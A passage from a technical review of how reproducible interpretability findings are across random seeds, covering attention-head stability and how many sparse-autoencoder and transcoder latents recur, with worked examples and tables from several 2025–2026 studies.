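The paper's most worrying claim for interpretability research is that unstable heads become more important in deeper layers. If so, the heads that matter most there would be the least likely to recur in models trained from other seeds. To measure importance, Bali and colleagues set the output of one head at a time to zero and recorded the rise in perplexity on their 100 prompts. They then correlated this rise with the heads' stability within each layer. A negative correlation means that removing less stable heads raised perplexity more.

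The correlations fell with depth, but Bali and colleagues call them small and somewhat noisy. Each is calculated from only 8, 12 or 16 heads. To be significant at the usual 5% level, a correlation must exceed about 0.71 in absolute value with 8 heads, or about 0.50 with 16. In their lay summary for the ICML conference, Bali and colleagues are more cautious than in the abstract and limit the claim to "some deeper layers".

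Attention sinks offer a simpler explanation for any real trend. A head that puts nearly all its attention on the first token has a close match in every seed and adds almost nothing to the residual stream, so removing it does little harm. A layer with several such heads would show a negative correlation between stability and importance even if the two were unrelated among the active heads. Repeating the test on active heads alone would separate the two explanations, but for now the claim is best treated as a hypothesis.

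### Heads that help resolve ambiguous words

In *Start Making Sense(s)*, Rivière and Trott (2025) studied how location varies for heads that help with one task, interpreting ambiguous nouns such as "lamb" in "marinated lamb" and "friendly lamb". To find these heads in Pythia models, they measured how much each head attends from the noun to the word that settles its meaning. They scored each model by how well the distance between its vectors for the noun in two sentences predicted people's ratings of how related the two meanings are.

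In the standard release of Pythia-14M, two heads in layer 3 stood out. One gave the modifier 76% of its attention on average. Disabling both lowered the score more than disabling two other heads in the same layer, a difference of about 21% of the intact model's score.

Rivière and Trott then repeated the search, but not the disabling, in nine other seeds. The largest changes in attention came between steps 1,000 and 2,000 in every seed, but the head with the most attention to the modifier was in layer 3 in about half the seeds and in layer 4 in the rest. A score that matches heads only within the same layer would miss such a head in about half of the comparisons between seeds.

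Trott found the same split between layers 3 and 4 when looking for previous-token heads in Pythia-14M, and the two studies may have found some of the same heads. In the test sentences the modifier comes directly before the noun, so any previous-token head would attend to it because of its position. Rivière and Trott checked for this in the standard release by inserting words between the modifier and the noun, as in "friendly sort of lamb". The head with the 76% average switched to the word just before the noun, while the other layer 3 head still attended to the modifier. They did not run this check on the nine seeds, so it is unknown whether each has a head that still attends to the modifier when other words come in between.

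## How many sparse-autoencoder latents return under a new seed

A feature can be spread over many neurons, so researchers usually look for features with a *sparse autoencoder*. This tool rewrites a model's activations as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. Each dictionary entry, called a *latent*, is a candidate feature of the model.

An autoencoder also starts from random weights, and a different start can produce a different dictionary. The experiments in this section change only the autoencoder seed and keep the language model fixed, so any disagreement between dictionaries comes from the autoencoders. The same disagreement would also appear in any comparison of two language models that relies on sparse autoencoders, so its size matters for the wider question.

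### How a sparse autoencoder works

The input x is one activation vector, for example the 768 numbers that an MLP block in Pythia-160M adds to the residual stream for one token. The autoencoder processes it in three steps:

1. The *encoder* computes a = Ex + e, where E is a matrix with one row per latent and e is a vector of offsets. Entry i of a measures how strongly the input points along latent i's encoder direction.
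2. A *sparsity rule* turns a into z by setting most of its entries to zero. The latents that remain above zero are active on this token.
3. The *decoder* computes x̂ = Dz + d. Column i of D is the direction that latent i adds to the reconstruction, and d is another vector of offsets.

Training adjusts E, e, D and d to reduce the squared error ‖x − x̂‖² over many tokens, while the language model's weights stay fixed. The dictionary usually has many more latents than x has entries, so without the sparsity rule the autoencoder could copy its input in countless ways, and its latents would have no particular meaning.

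The older sparsity rule combines ReLU with an *L1 penalty*. The penalty makes every entry that ReLU leaves above zero costly. Braun, Taylor and colleagues (2024), in *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning*, use it as their baseline, with a loss of the form

‖x − x̂‖² + φ Σᵢ zᵢ

where φ sets the strength of the penalty. The newer *TopK* rule keeps the k largest entries, sets the rest to zero and needs no penalty.

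Suppose a dictionary has four latents and a = (3, 0.4, −1, 2). ReLU gives z = (3, 0.4, 0, 2), and the penalty is 5.4φ. Training tends to remove the 0.4 if it reduces the reconstruction error by less than it adds to the penalty, but the penalty also pushes the 3 and the 2 down. TopK with k = 2 gives (3, 0, 0, 2), which removes the 0.4 without shrinking the 3 or the 2. TopK also keeps the number of active latents fixed, while with ReLU it varies from token to token.

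### Matching the latents of two dictionaries

Like the neurons in an MLP block, the latents in a dictionary can appear in any order, so researchers have to pair them up before comparing two dictionaries. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2026) uses the Hungarian algorithm to do this. The algorithm matches each latent in one dictionary with its own partner in the other, choosing the pairs that maximize the total cosine similarity between their directions.

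In an invented example, dictionaries A and B have three latents each, with these cosines between their decoder directions:

| | B1 | B2 | B3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 0.95 | 0.80 | 0.10 |
| A2 | 0.90 | 0.30 | 0.15 |
| A3 | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.40 |

A1 and A2 are both closest to B1, but only one of them can be paired with it. If A1 is paired with B1, the best remaining match for A2 is B2, and the total is 0.95 + 0.30 + 0.40 = 1.65. The algorithm instead pairs A1 with B2, A2 with B1 and A3 with B3, for a higher total of 2.10.

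Paulo and Belrose run the algorithm once on the decoder directions and once on the encoder directions. A latent counts as *shared* if it gets the same partner both times and both cosines are at least 0.7. Suppose the encoder matching in the example produces the same three pairs, with cosines of 0.75, 0.60 and 0.35. Only A1 is then shared, which is one latent in three. A2's encoder cosine is too low, as are both of A3's cosines.

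In their main experiment, Paulo and Belrose trained sparse autoencoders on the output of the sixth MLP block in Pythia-160M. Each autoencoder had 32,768 latents and was trained on 8 billion tokens of the Pile. Two autoencoders that differed only in their seed shared 42% of their latents.

Chance matches contribute almost nothing to this percentage, so it has a clearer baseline than the stability scores for attention heads. Two random directions in a space of 768 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.04, and even the best of 32,768 random candidates would reach only about 0.15. Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026) checked this in *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* by randomly rotating one of their two dictionaries, after which no pair of latents reached a cosine of 0.7.

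A cosine of 0.7 allows an angle of about 46 degrees, so two matched latents could respond to different things. Lim and colleagues tested this too, on Pythia-70m. The activations of latents matched across seeds had a median correlation of 0.90, while the correlation with the next-best candidate was at most 0.03. Matched latents therefore seem to respond to the same tokens.

The exact percentage depends on the threshold. In the main experiment, latents with the same partner in both matchings had an average cosine of 0.72, so many of them must be close to the 0.7 threshold. The matching algorithm matters much less. Paulo and Belrose got almost the same percentage when they matched each latent to its nearest neighbour, even if that neighbour was already matched to another latent.

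Other papers report looser measures, which can make a dictionary look more reproducible. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026) reports the average cosine with the nearest neighbour and the share of latents whose nearest neighbour has a cosine above 0.7, alongside the stricter count of shared latents. It also ignores the sign of the cosine, so two latents that point in opposite directions count as similar.

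Paulo and Belrose trained all these autoencoders on the same data in the same order. Lim and colleagues did the same and think it makes latents easier to match across seeds, so fully independent runs would probably share fewer latents. Sharing a seed could also inflate the overlap. Paulo and Belrose learned from Google DeepMind's interpretability team that every autoencoder in Gemma Scope, a public collection for the Gemma 2 models, started from the same seed. They suspect this helps explain why another group found good matches between the dictionaries of neighbouring layers.

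### Comparing more than two runs

A latent that is missing from one other run might appear in a third. Paulo and Belrose tested this by training seven more autoencoders, for a total of nine, and counting the latents in each that had no counterpart in any of the other eight. These latents still made up about 35% of the dictionary.

If every latent had the same 42% chance of returning in each new run, only about 1% would be missing from all eight (0.58 to the eighth power). The actual share is far higher, so latents must differ greatly in how likely they are to return. The share of latents found in only one run fell slowly as the number of runs grew, and the best-fitting curve levelled off above zero, so even with more autoencoders, some latents would probably have no counterpart.

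In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) measured how often each latent returned. They trained 96 TopK autoencoders with 16,384 latents each on layer 7 of GPT-2 and looked for each latent of one run in the other 95, comparing only decoder directions. On average, a latent returned in about 75% of the runs. About 52% of the latents returned in at least 95% of the runs, and about 10% in at most 5%.

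These dictionaries look more reproducible than those for Pythia-160M, but they are half as wide, were trained on the residual stream of a different model, and had their latents matched by a looser rule. In both studies, a large group of latents returns almost every time and another group hardly ever does.

### The effect of dictionary width

Paulo and Belrose found that wider dictionaries share a smaller fraction of their latents when everything else stays the same. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) give numbers for a wide range of sizes in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*:

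| Latents in the dictionary | Active latents per text | Latents matched under a new seed | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 32 | 470 | 91.8% |
| 4,096 | 32 | 3,564 | 87.0% |
| 32,768 | 64 | 17,856 | 54.5% |

The activations here are the outputs of gemini-embedding-2, which turns a whole text into a single vector of 3,072 numbers for uses such as search, rather than internal activations of a model that generates text. The matching rule is also more lenient than that of Paulo and Belrose. It compares only decoder directions and maximizes the number of pairs with a cosine of at least 0.7. The 54.5% here is therefore not directly comparable to the 42% for Pythia-160M, although both dictionaries have 32,768 latents.

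In the last row, the width changes and the number of active latents doubles, which also tends to reduce the overlap. The doubling probably does not account for most of the drop of more than 30 percentage points, because going from 32 to 64 active latents lowered the share of stable latents by about 10 points in tests by Gerasimov and colleagues.

The number of matched latents rises even though the percentage falls. The widest dictionary has about 14,300 more matched latents than the one with 4,096, so about half of the additional latents have a match. Peng and colleagues explain this by proposing that a text model has a fixed set of features and that a larger dictionary recovers more of them, starting with the most common. Consistent with this, 72.6% of the latents in the 4,096-latent dictionary had a match in every larger dictionary they trained, up to 131,072 latents. On this account, a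 wide dictionary would contain most of what a narrow one finds, plus many rarer latents that depend more on the seed.

The smallest dictionary in these studies has 15 latents. Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2026) trained it for *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* to sort the steps in a model's written reasoning into categories such as checking a result. They used activations from layer 16 of Open-Reasoner-Zero-7B, averaged over each sentence. Across five seeds, an average of 93.3% of the latents (14 of 15) matched, with a mean cosine of 0.886.

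With so few latents, the autoencoder must use each one for a major pattern in the data, and there are few ways to choose those patterns. Venhoff and colleagues reasonably conclude that their categories do not depend much on the seed. But averaging over sentences removes most of the detail that larger dictionaries capture, so the result does not extend to the thousands of latents researchers use to study individual tokens.

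### The effect of the sparsity rule and the number of active latents

Paulo and Belrose found that autoencoders with ReLU and an L1 penalty overlap more across seeds than TopK autoencoders, even with similar numbers of active latents. Gerasimov and colleagues compared more types of autoencoder on layer 7 of GPT-2, all with 16,384 latents. *BatchTopK* applies the TopK limit to a whole batch of tokens, so some tokens can use more latents than others. *JumpReLU* learns a separate threshold for each latent, and *HierarchicalTopK* trains one dictionary to work with several values of k.

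| Sparsity rule | Active latents per token | Variance explained | Return in at least 95% of runs | Return in at most 5% of runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with L1 | 62 | 83.3% | 81.0% | 0.3% |
| ReLU with L1 | 91 | 85.6% | 76.4% | 0.6% |
| TopK | 32 | 86.2% | 61.9% | 5.3% |
| TopK | 64 | 89.2% | 52.2% | 9.8% |
| TopK | 80 | 90.2% | 49.9% | 11.8% |
| BatchTopK | 64 | 89.2% | 52.3% | 9.7% |
| HierarchicalTopK | 64 | 87.6% | 71.6% | 2.8% |
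| JumpReLU | 58 | 88.4% | 62.0% | 3.4% |
| JumpReLU | 93 | 90.2% | 60.2% | 3.8% |

Variance explained measures how well the autoencoder reconstructs the activations. With about 60 active latents, ReLU is far more stable than TopK but explains less variance. Gerasimov and colleagues describe this as a trade-off between stability and reconstruction. The trade-off is not strict, because JumpReLU with 93 active latents explains as much variance as TopK with 80 and is about 10 points more stable. ReLU with 91 active latents is also more stable than TopK with 32 and reconstructs almost as well, but it needs nearly three times as many active latents.

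Paulo and Belrose attribute the disagreement between seeds to the many local optima of the loss where training can end. They suggest that TopK makes this worse because its output jumps when one latent replaces another in the top k. BatchTopK gives nearly the same results as TopK, so applying the limit to each token or to the whole batch seems to make little difference.

The sparsity rule also helps explain why earlier work on GPT-2 found more than 90% of latents shared between seeds. Paulo and Belrose, who cite Braun and colleagues for this result, note that those autoencoders used ReLU and had fewer latents. The sparsity rule is probably the more important difference, because the difference in size is less clear than Paulo and Belrose suggest. Braun and colleagues' GPT-2 dictionaries started with 46,080 latents, of which about 26,000 remained in use in one typical case, while a GPT-2 dictionary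 with the ratio that Paulo and Belrose report would have about 27,600. The training objective also matters, since Braun and colleagues found that the latents were not robust across seeds when they trained autoencoders to preserve the model's predictions instead of its activations.

In all three studies that varied k, the number of latents active at once, TopK autoencoders with a higher k agreed less across seeds. For autoencoders with 8,192 latents on Pythia-70m, Lim and colleagues counted a latent as stable if it had a match in both of two other runs. The share of stable latents fell from 64.2% at k = 64 to 55.7% at k = 128 and 3.4% at k = 256.

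Much of the last drop comes from latents that never activate, which made up 69% of the dictionary at k = 256. But even among the latents in regular use, only about 16% were stable. The activations in Pythia-70m have 512 entries, so an autoencoder with 256 active latents is hardly sparse. It can represent the same vector in many ways, and the seed has more influence on which one it learns.

### The effect of longer training

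Longer training makes dictionaries more alike, but the gains shrink. Gerasimov and colleagues trained TopK autoencoders on between 10 million and 10 billion tokens. The share of latents that almost never return fell early and then levelled off at about 8%, so undertraining does not explain all the disagreement.

Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) varied the amount of data rather than the seed in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*. They compared autoencoders trained on small samples of activations from Gemma-2-2B with one trained on 500 million tokens, using the same rule for shared latents as Paulo and Belrose:

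| Tokens in the sample | Shared latents, ReLU | Shared latents, BatchTopK |
|---|---|---|
| 5 million | 28.4% | 2.2% |
| 25 million | 41.1% | 16.9% |
| 50 million | 47.3% | 28.9% |

By 25 to 50 million tokens, the reconstructions were already close to those of the full run, although fewer than half of the latents were shared. Two dictionaries can therefore reconstruct the same activations about equally well with largely different latents, so a good reconstruction is no evidence that another run would find the same ones. ReLU again scores higher than BatchTopK, but the comparison is loose because some of Ghosh and colleagues' ReLU autoencoders had around 1,000 active latents per token, while their BatchTopK autoencoders had 80 or 160.

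### Why the lower figure for Llama is not an effect of model size alone

The lowest overlap that Paulo and Belrose highlight is for Llama 3 8B, the largest model they tested. In a dictionary of 131,072 latents for one of its MLP blocks, only 30% of the latents were shared between seeds, compared with 42% for Pythia-160M. This could mean that larger models have less reproducible features, and Paulo and Belrose remark that autoencoders seem to diverge with increasing scale.

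Some or all of the 12-point drop could come from differences other than model size. The Llama dictionary has four times as many latents as the Pythia one, and widening the dictionary lowers the overlap within Pythia-160M. The autoencoders also trained on different corpora, the Pile for Pythia and RedPajama V2 for Llama.

Paulo and Belrose try to make the comparison fair by giving each dictionary the same number of latents relative to the size of its input. They report a ratio of 36, although the latent counts above give about 43 for Pythia and 32 for Llama. Even an equal ratio would not isolate the effect of model size, because nobody knows whether the number of features in a model grows in proportion to the length of its activation vectors. If it grows more slowly, the larger model's dictionary has more room for rare latents that depend on the seed. Giving every dictionary the same number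 of latents could bias the comparison the other way, because a larger model's dictionary might then include only its most common features, which are the easiest to reproduce.

Results from other models do not show a steady decline with size. Lim and colleagues kept the ratio at 16 and k at 64 for three Pythia models:

| Model | Latents | Training tokens for the autoencoder | Stable latents |
|---|---|---|---|
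| Pythia-70m | 8,192 | 1 billion | 64.2% |
| Pythia-160m | 12,288 | 1 billion | 67.2% |
| Pythia-410m | 16,384 | 500 million | 56.2% |

The share of latents that return rises slightly and then falls, but the autoencoders for the largest model had only half as much training, which by itself would lower the share. The 15-latent dictionary reached 93% on a 7-billion-parameter model, nearly the size of Llama 3 8B, so a large model can still have a high match rate if the dictionary is small enough.

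### Unmatched latents can still be interpretable

Researchers could discard the latents that fail to return if all of them were meaningless. To test whether they were, Paulo and Belrose had Llama 3.1 70B Instruct write a short explanation of each latent from 40 examples of text. The same model then used the explanation to judge which of 200 other passages activated the latent, half of which did. The score is the share of correct answers, so guessing would give 0.5. The average across the dictionary was 0.72.

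Latents that appeared in more runs had higher scores on average, but a significant fraction of those found in only one run also scored well. One latent without a counterpart responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases and scored 0.865. Its assigned partner in the other dictionary had a cosine similarity of only 0.10 with it and responded to short groups of characters inside longer words. Paulo and Belrose chose this pair to illustrate the contrast, so it is not typical.

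They conclude that any single run misses some interpretable features, and that a dictionary is a useful way to divide up the activations rather than a complete list of the features a model uses. However, a good explanation does not prove that the model uses a feature. Gerasimov and colleagues also trained autoencoders on an untrained GPT-2 model with random weights. Few of the latents returned under a new seed, but some still got high scores for their explanations.

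## What the latents that do not return represent

A latent with no counterpart under a new autoencoder seed could have one of three explanations. It may be noise, an arbitrary direction left by training that corresponds to nothing in the language model. It may be a real feature that the other autoencoder had too few latents to include. Or the two autoencoders may cover the same region of activation space with different sets of directions, in which case neither is missing anything.

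| Explanation | What we should find if it is right |
|---|---|
| Noise | Removing the latent does little harm, and similar latents appear in models that have learned nothing |
| No room | The feature turns up in some other runs, more often if it is common, and wider dictionaries contain more recurring latents |
| Different axes | The unmatched latents of two dictionaries lie in the same region, although they do not line up one by one |

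Each explanation could be true of some latents. The difference matters in practice because a wider dictionary helps only if room is the problem.

### Two sets of axes for one plane

Suppose that some activations vary only within a plane. Latents cannot have negative activations, so a dictionary needs at least three directions to reach every point. Dictionary A places them at 0, 120 and 240 degrees, and dictionary B places them halfway between. Every latent in A is then 60 degrees from the nearest latent in B. The cosine is 0.5, below the usual threshold of 0.7, so the two dictionaries share no latents. Both can still reconstruct the point (0.87, 0.50) exactly:

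| | Directions | Activations |
|---|---|---|
| Dictionary A | 0°, 120°, 240° | 1.15, 0.58, 0 |
| Dictionary B | 60°, 180°, 300° | 1.15, 0, 0.58 |

Dictionaries A and B each use two active latents with the same total activation. If the points are spread evenly around the plane, neither dictionary is better, and the seed can determine which one is learned. If the points cluster at 0, 120 and 240 degrees, A needs one latent per point and B needs two, so a sparsity rule favours A. Dictionaries trained from different seeds should therefore differ most where the data do not cluster around a few directions.

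Something similar can happen with the concepts considered in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (Bhalla, Fel and colleagues, 2026), which vary continuously along a curved shape. An autoencoder can capture the shape with a small group of latents whose combinations cover all of it, or it can divide it among latents that each respond to one stretch. Two runs could easily divide it at different points.

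### Reappearance probability

Gerasimov and colleagues define a latent's *reappearance probability* as the share of other runs in which it returns. In their 96 dictionaries for layer 7 of GPT-2, the mean was about 0.75. They call a latent *stable* if its probability is at least 0.95 and *unstable* if it is at most 0.05.

That mean is the share of latents that a typical second run would match, so it is the same kind of measure as the 42% for Pythia-160M and the 30% for Llama 3 8B. The figures do not conflict, because the dictionaries have different widths and were trained on different models, and Paulo and Belrose also require the encoder directions to match.

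Differences in model and width cannot explain the whole gap. When Gerasimov and colleagues trained dictionaries of 32,768 latents on the residual stream of Pythia-160M, between 53% and 57% of the latents returned in at least 95% of runs, depending on the layer. Paulo and Belrose found 42% for nearly the same model at the same width. The rest of the gap probably comes from the encoder requirement, differences in training, and Paulo and Belrose's use of an MLP block's output.

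*Position* (Song, Muhamed and colleagues, 2025) reports a third figure, also for Pythia-160M, which is an average cosine similarity of 0.80 between matched latents. This does not mean that 80% of the latents returned.

### How much the unstable latents matter

Gerasimov and colleagues tested the importance of unstable latents by setting randomly chosen ones to zero. Unstable latents are active on only 0.18% of tokens on average, compared with 0.44% for stable ones, so the team removed four times as many unstable latents as stable ones. Based on those averages, the unstable group accounted for about 1.6 times as many activations. Even so, removing it barely changed the variance explained, while removing the smaller stable group lowered it much more. GPT-2's next-token loss followed the same pattern when the team fed the reconstructions back into the model.

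We would expect this if unstable latents were noise, but also if they were rare features. A latent that responds to an uncommon word fragment has little effect on the average loss, even if the model uses it.

Automatically written explanations suggest that many unstable latents respond to word fragments. Among latents with reasonably accurate explanations, the word "substring" appeared in 38.9% of explanations for unstable latents and 11.3% of those for stable ones. The word "phrase" appeared in 4.1% of explanations for unstable latents and 32.0% of those for stable ones. For example, one unstable latent responded to "wr" at the start of words, and one stable latent responded to the phrase "no longer".

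### Rare features and limited room

If room is the problem, the rarest features should be the first to go missing. Song and colleagues matched the latents of two dictionaries for Pythia-160M and grouped them by how often they activate:

| Activations per million tokens | Latents | Mean cosine with the match |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 to 2.4 | 127 | 0.51 |
| 2.4 to 54 | 2,542 | 0.74 |
| 54 to 1,200 | 10,013 | 0.84 |
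| 1,200 to 26,700 | 3,548 | 0.89 |
| 26,700 to 592,200 | 33 | 0.96 |

The trend fits Peng and colleagues' proposal that dictionaries recover the most common features first. But rarity does not explain every unmatched latent. Paulo and Belrose found a significant number that activate more often than the average latent found in every run.

Widening the dictionary also has mixed results. In layer 4 of GPT-2, going from 16,384 to 65,536 latents reduced the unstable share from 21.9% to 8.8%, as expected if a lack of room causes the instability. In layer 7 of Pythia-160M, the same change raised it from 6.2% to 46.8%.

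Autoencoders trained from different seeds can also disagree when they have more latents than there are features to learn. Song and colleagues generated data from 80 known features and trained autoencoders with 160 latents. The learned directions matched the true ones with an average cosine of 0.95, but matched those from another seed with an average of only 0.77. With spare latents, several can fit the same feature about equally well, and each run ends up with a different selection. With 80 latents for 800 true features, both averages were lower, at 0.75 and 0.60.

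### A region that every run reproduces

The strongest evidence for the axes explanation is that unstable latents occupy a part of activation space that is similar from run to run. Gerasimov and colleagues trained a simple classifier to identify one run's unstable latents from their decoder directions, and it worked nearly as well on the latents of another run.

The team measured how many dimensions this part covers with the *effective rank*. For a set of decoder directions, one first computes the singular values, which measure how far the set extends along each of several perpendicular axes. If pₖ is the share of the k-th value in their total, then

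effective rank = exp(−Σ pₖ ln pₖ)

Four equal shares give an effective rank of 4, while shares of 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1 give about 2.6. In sets of equal size, unstable latents had an effective rank of about 450 to 500, or 59% to 65% of GPT-2's 768 dimensions, compared with about 620, or 80% to 81%, for stable latents.

The main axes of one run's unstable latents also captured nearly as much of the variation among a second run's unstable latents as the second run's own main axes did. This is close agreement, because a run's own main axes capture the most variation possible for a given number of dimensions.

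This evidence supports the axes explanation less strongly than it may seem. The region has 450 dimensions, far more than a plane's two. All the autoencoders also learn from the same activations, so even latents that fit noise would tend to point in directions where those activations vary. A more direct test would be to check whether the unstable latents of one run can reproduce what those of another run contribute on the same tokens.

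To show that the mechanism is possible, Gerasimov and colleagues built artificial activations with 32 dimensions and 100 known features. Eighty features pointed in general directions, and the other 20 all lay in one plane. Each activation was a sum of eight features. Autoencoders recovered the first 80 in almost every run, but the features in the plane had a reappearance probability of only about 0.25. The latents that covered the plane still spanned a similar subspace in each run.

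This example has a correct set of 20 directions, but the autoencoders do not find it. Gerasimov and colleagues could partly recover it by subtracting the other features and clustering what remained, but only because they knew how many features to look for. Autoencoders can therefore learn different axes even when one set is correct. The team also cautions that the example does not prove that all unstable latents in real models arise this way.

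### Latents that copy neurons

Some latents may return simply because they are near-copies of single neurons. In *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) found that this is true of many latents in *transcoders*, which resemble sparse autoencoders but learn to predict the output of an MLP block from its input. The copied neurons are in that same block.

The main comparison used layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B, which has 10,240 neurons. Each neuron counted as two units, for a total of 20,480, because it can be strongly positive or strongly negative and the two often mean different things. A latent counted as a copy if its encoder and decoder directions both had a cosine above 0.7 with those of a single unit. It counted as recurring if it met the same standard with a latent from a second seed. The last column below is the difference between the two columns before it.

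| Latents in the transcoder | Recurring | Recurring neuron copies | Other recurring latents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32,000 | 9,800 | 7,600 | 2,200 |
| 65,000 | 13,000 | 9,600 | 3,400 |
| 128,000 | 16,500 | 11,100 | 5,400 |
| 256,000 | 20,400 | 12,600 | 7,800 |
| 1 million | 22,000 | 10,500 | 11,500 |

At every width except the largest, most recurring latents copy neurons. These latents can be expected to recur because every transcoder for this layer learns from the same neurons. For the same reason, their recurrence is weak evidence about other language models, where only a few percent of neurons have a counterpart.

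A transcoder about 32 times as wide has little more than twice as many recurring latents. Shabalin and Piotrowski conclude that widening does not lead to many new stable latents. Within that total, however, the number of recurring latents that do not copy neurons increases fivefold, so wider transcoders do continue to learn new latents that appear with both seeds.

Many of the remaining latents seem to be left over from random initialization. In a TopK transcoder with 262,000 latents, the encoder directions of neuron copies had a median cosine of about zero with their starting values. The median for the other latents was 0.48, while two unrelated directions in this space typically have a cosine of about 0.02. This is the most direct support for the noise explanation, because it shows that these latents still partly match their random starting directions after training. But the transcoder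 was trained on only about 490 million tokens, compared with 8 billion in Paulo and Belrose's main experiment, and longer training might have moved more latents away from their starting directions.

The pattern also depends on the sparsity rule. JumpReLU transcoders with 262,000 latents had about 67,000 recurring latents and 13,000 neuron copies, so most of the recurring latents were not neuron copies. Shabalin and Piotrowski do not know what these other latents are. Ordinary TopK autoencoders trained on the output of the same MLP block behaved like the TopK transcoders. Only 4.8% of the autoencoders' latents recurred, and about three quarters of those copied neurons by a looser standard.

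Transcoders can detect things that no single neuron does, which is evidence that the latents that do not return are not all noise. For each of 1,500 common word pairs, such as "social security", the team found the latent in the first six layers of Gemma 3 4B that best detected it. For 75.6% of the pairs, the text that most strongly activated this latent contained the pair. For single neurons, the figure was 0%.

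Shabalin and Piotrowski did not check whether these particular latents recur, so this does not quite show that *unstable* latents detect real word pairs. The 75.6% comes from a JumpReLU transcoder, the kind with many recurring latents that do not copy neurons. For a plain TopK transcoder for Qwen 3 4B, the figure was only 2.6%. The word pairs are real properties of the text, but the test also does not show whether the model itself uses them as units.

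### Controls with untrained models

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained autoencoders on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and on copies with random weights. A language model wrote an explanation of each latent and used it to predict where the latent activates. In many settings, these predictions were about as accurate for the random models as for the trained ones, especially at larger sizes.

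Accuracy fell to near chance when the team gave a token a new random vector every time it occurred. A random transformer usually receives the same vector for each occurrence of a token and passes some of that information on, so an autoencoder can find latents that detect particular tokens. Consistent with this, Heap and colleagues found that latents in later layers of trained models responded to a wider range of tokens than those in early layers, while latents in later layers of random models still responded to only one or a few tokens.

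Recurrence distinguishes trained models from random ones better, since few latents from Gerasimov and colleagues' random GPT-2 returned under a new seed. The trained GPT-2's unstable latents, such as those for word fragments and capital letters, look rather like the simple latents of random models. Some may reflect the spelling of the input more than anything GPT-2 computes from it, although neither study compared the two groups directly.

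### Massive activations

The masking test suggests that the latents a model depends on are mostly stable, but Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, found the opposite for the most important latents in GPT-2. They measured each latent's importance by how much the loss rose when they set it to zero. Of the 50 most important latents, 47 had no match in another run, compared with about 27 of 50 chosen at random.

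The cause is a small number of enormous values in the residual stream, called *massive activations*, which help to produce attention sinks. In the layer of GPT-2 that Delisle and Tan studied, they put 97% of the variance along a single direction. A TopK autoencoder can reconstruct this direction with one latent or with several that partly cancel. For example, it can produce the vector (10, 0) in two ways:

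- one latent pointing along (1, 0), with an activation of 10
- two latents pointing along (0.8, 0.6) and (0.8, −0.6), each with an activation of 6.25

Both reconstruct the input exactly, and TopK does not penalize the second for its larger total activation. Removing one of the two latents changes the reconstruction to (5, −3.75). The second entry should be zero, so the removed latent looks important partly because it was cancelling an error from the other. In four models, removing only the part of each top-50 latent that lay outside the dominant direction produced 88% to 100% of the damage.

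An L1 penalty favours the single latent, because its total activation is 10 instead of 12.5. Adding this penalty to the TopK loss on GPT-2 raised the share of the top 50 latents that recurred from 6.4% to 94.9%, with almost no change in sparsity or reconstruction error. Delisle and Tan also removed the dominant direction before training and added it back afterwards, which raised that share from 4–39.5% to 73–99.5% in the affected models. The two Gemma 2 models, in which the dominant direction accounts for less of the variance, hardly needed a fix.

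The latents responsible make up only about 1% of a dictionary. Across all latents, importance had a weak positive correlation with recurrence, which is consistent with the masking test. After the dominant direction was removed, only 44% to 68% of all latents had a match in another run, so massive activations do not explain most of the disagreement.

### Making dictionaries more consistent

Other methods apply to the whole dictionary. Gerasimov and colleagues pooled the latents of several runs, removed near-duplicates and used the 16,384 with the highest reappearance probabilities to initialize a new autoencoder. After brief further training, it explained about as much variance as an ordinary one and had far fewer unstable latents. Some of its latents drifted towards less reproducible directions during that training, which suggests those directions help somewhat with reconstruction.

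*Beyond SAEs* (Choi, Lim and colleagues, 2026) replaces the encoder. An ordinary encoder estimates all the activations in one step, and its errors affect how the dictionary changes during training. The new method searches, for each input, for the non-negative activations that minimize the squared reconstruction error plus an L1 penalty. It then re-estimates the active entries without the penalty and updates the dictionary. It also discourages latents that are active together from pointing in similar directions. Across four vision and language settings, agreement between seeds was 17.6% higher for directions and 35.9% higher for activations than the average of six existing methods. Some of the usual disagreement therefore seems to come from poor activation estimates during training rather than from the language model.

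### Whether agreement is evidence of truth

A mathematical result gives one reason to trust dictionaries that agree. Song and colleagues consider activations that are exact sums of at most k features from a fixed list. Suppose two autoencoders each reconstruct these activations perfectly with k active latents, and in each autoencoder no two different sets of k latent activations produce the same vector. Given enough varied data, their dictionaries must be identical apart from the order and scale of the latents. Real autoencoders don't meet these conditions because they always leave some variance unexplained.

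Experiments with known features support the same conclusion. Choi and colleagues compared several methods on 16 kinds of artificial data and found that agreement between seeds correlated at 0.90 with recovery of the true directions and at 0.99 with recovery of the true activations. But they built those data from sparse features, so the correlations show that agreement is a good guide if language models also store information as sparse features. They do not show that language models store information this way.

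A procedure can also be consistent without finding the right features. Principal component analysis gives the same directions every time on the same data, but that doesn't make each component a feature of the model. Agreement between autoencoders that all start from the same seed is equally uninformative. When Shabalin and Piotrowski started transcoders from neuron directions, the share of latents whose encoder had a cosine above 0.5 with a neuron rose from 11% to 92%. Much of that alignment comes from the starting point, so it isn't independent evidence that neurons are the right units.

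Recurrence across seeds is stronger evidence that a latent is not noise than that a particular set of features is the right one. A latent that appears in many independent runs is unlikely to be a chance result of one run, but the model may not use it, and a latent that does not recur may still be one of several good descriptions of the same activity. The review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) therefore advises researchers to report stability across seeds but to treat a dictionary as one valid approximation.

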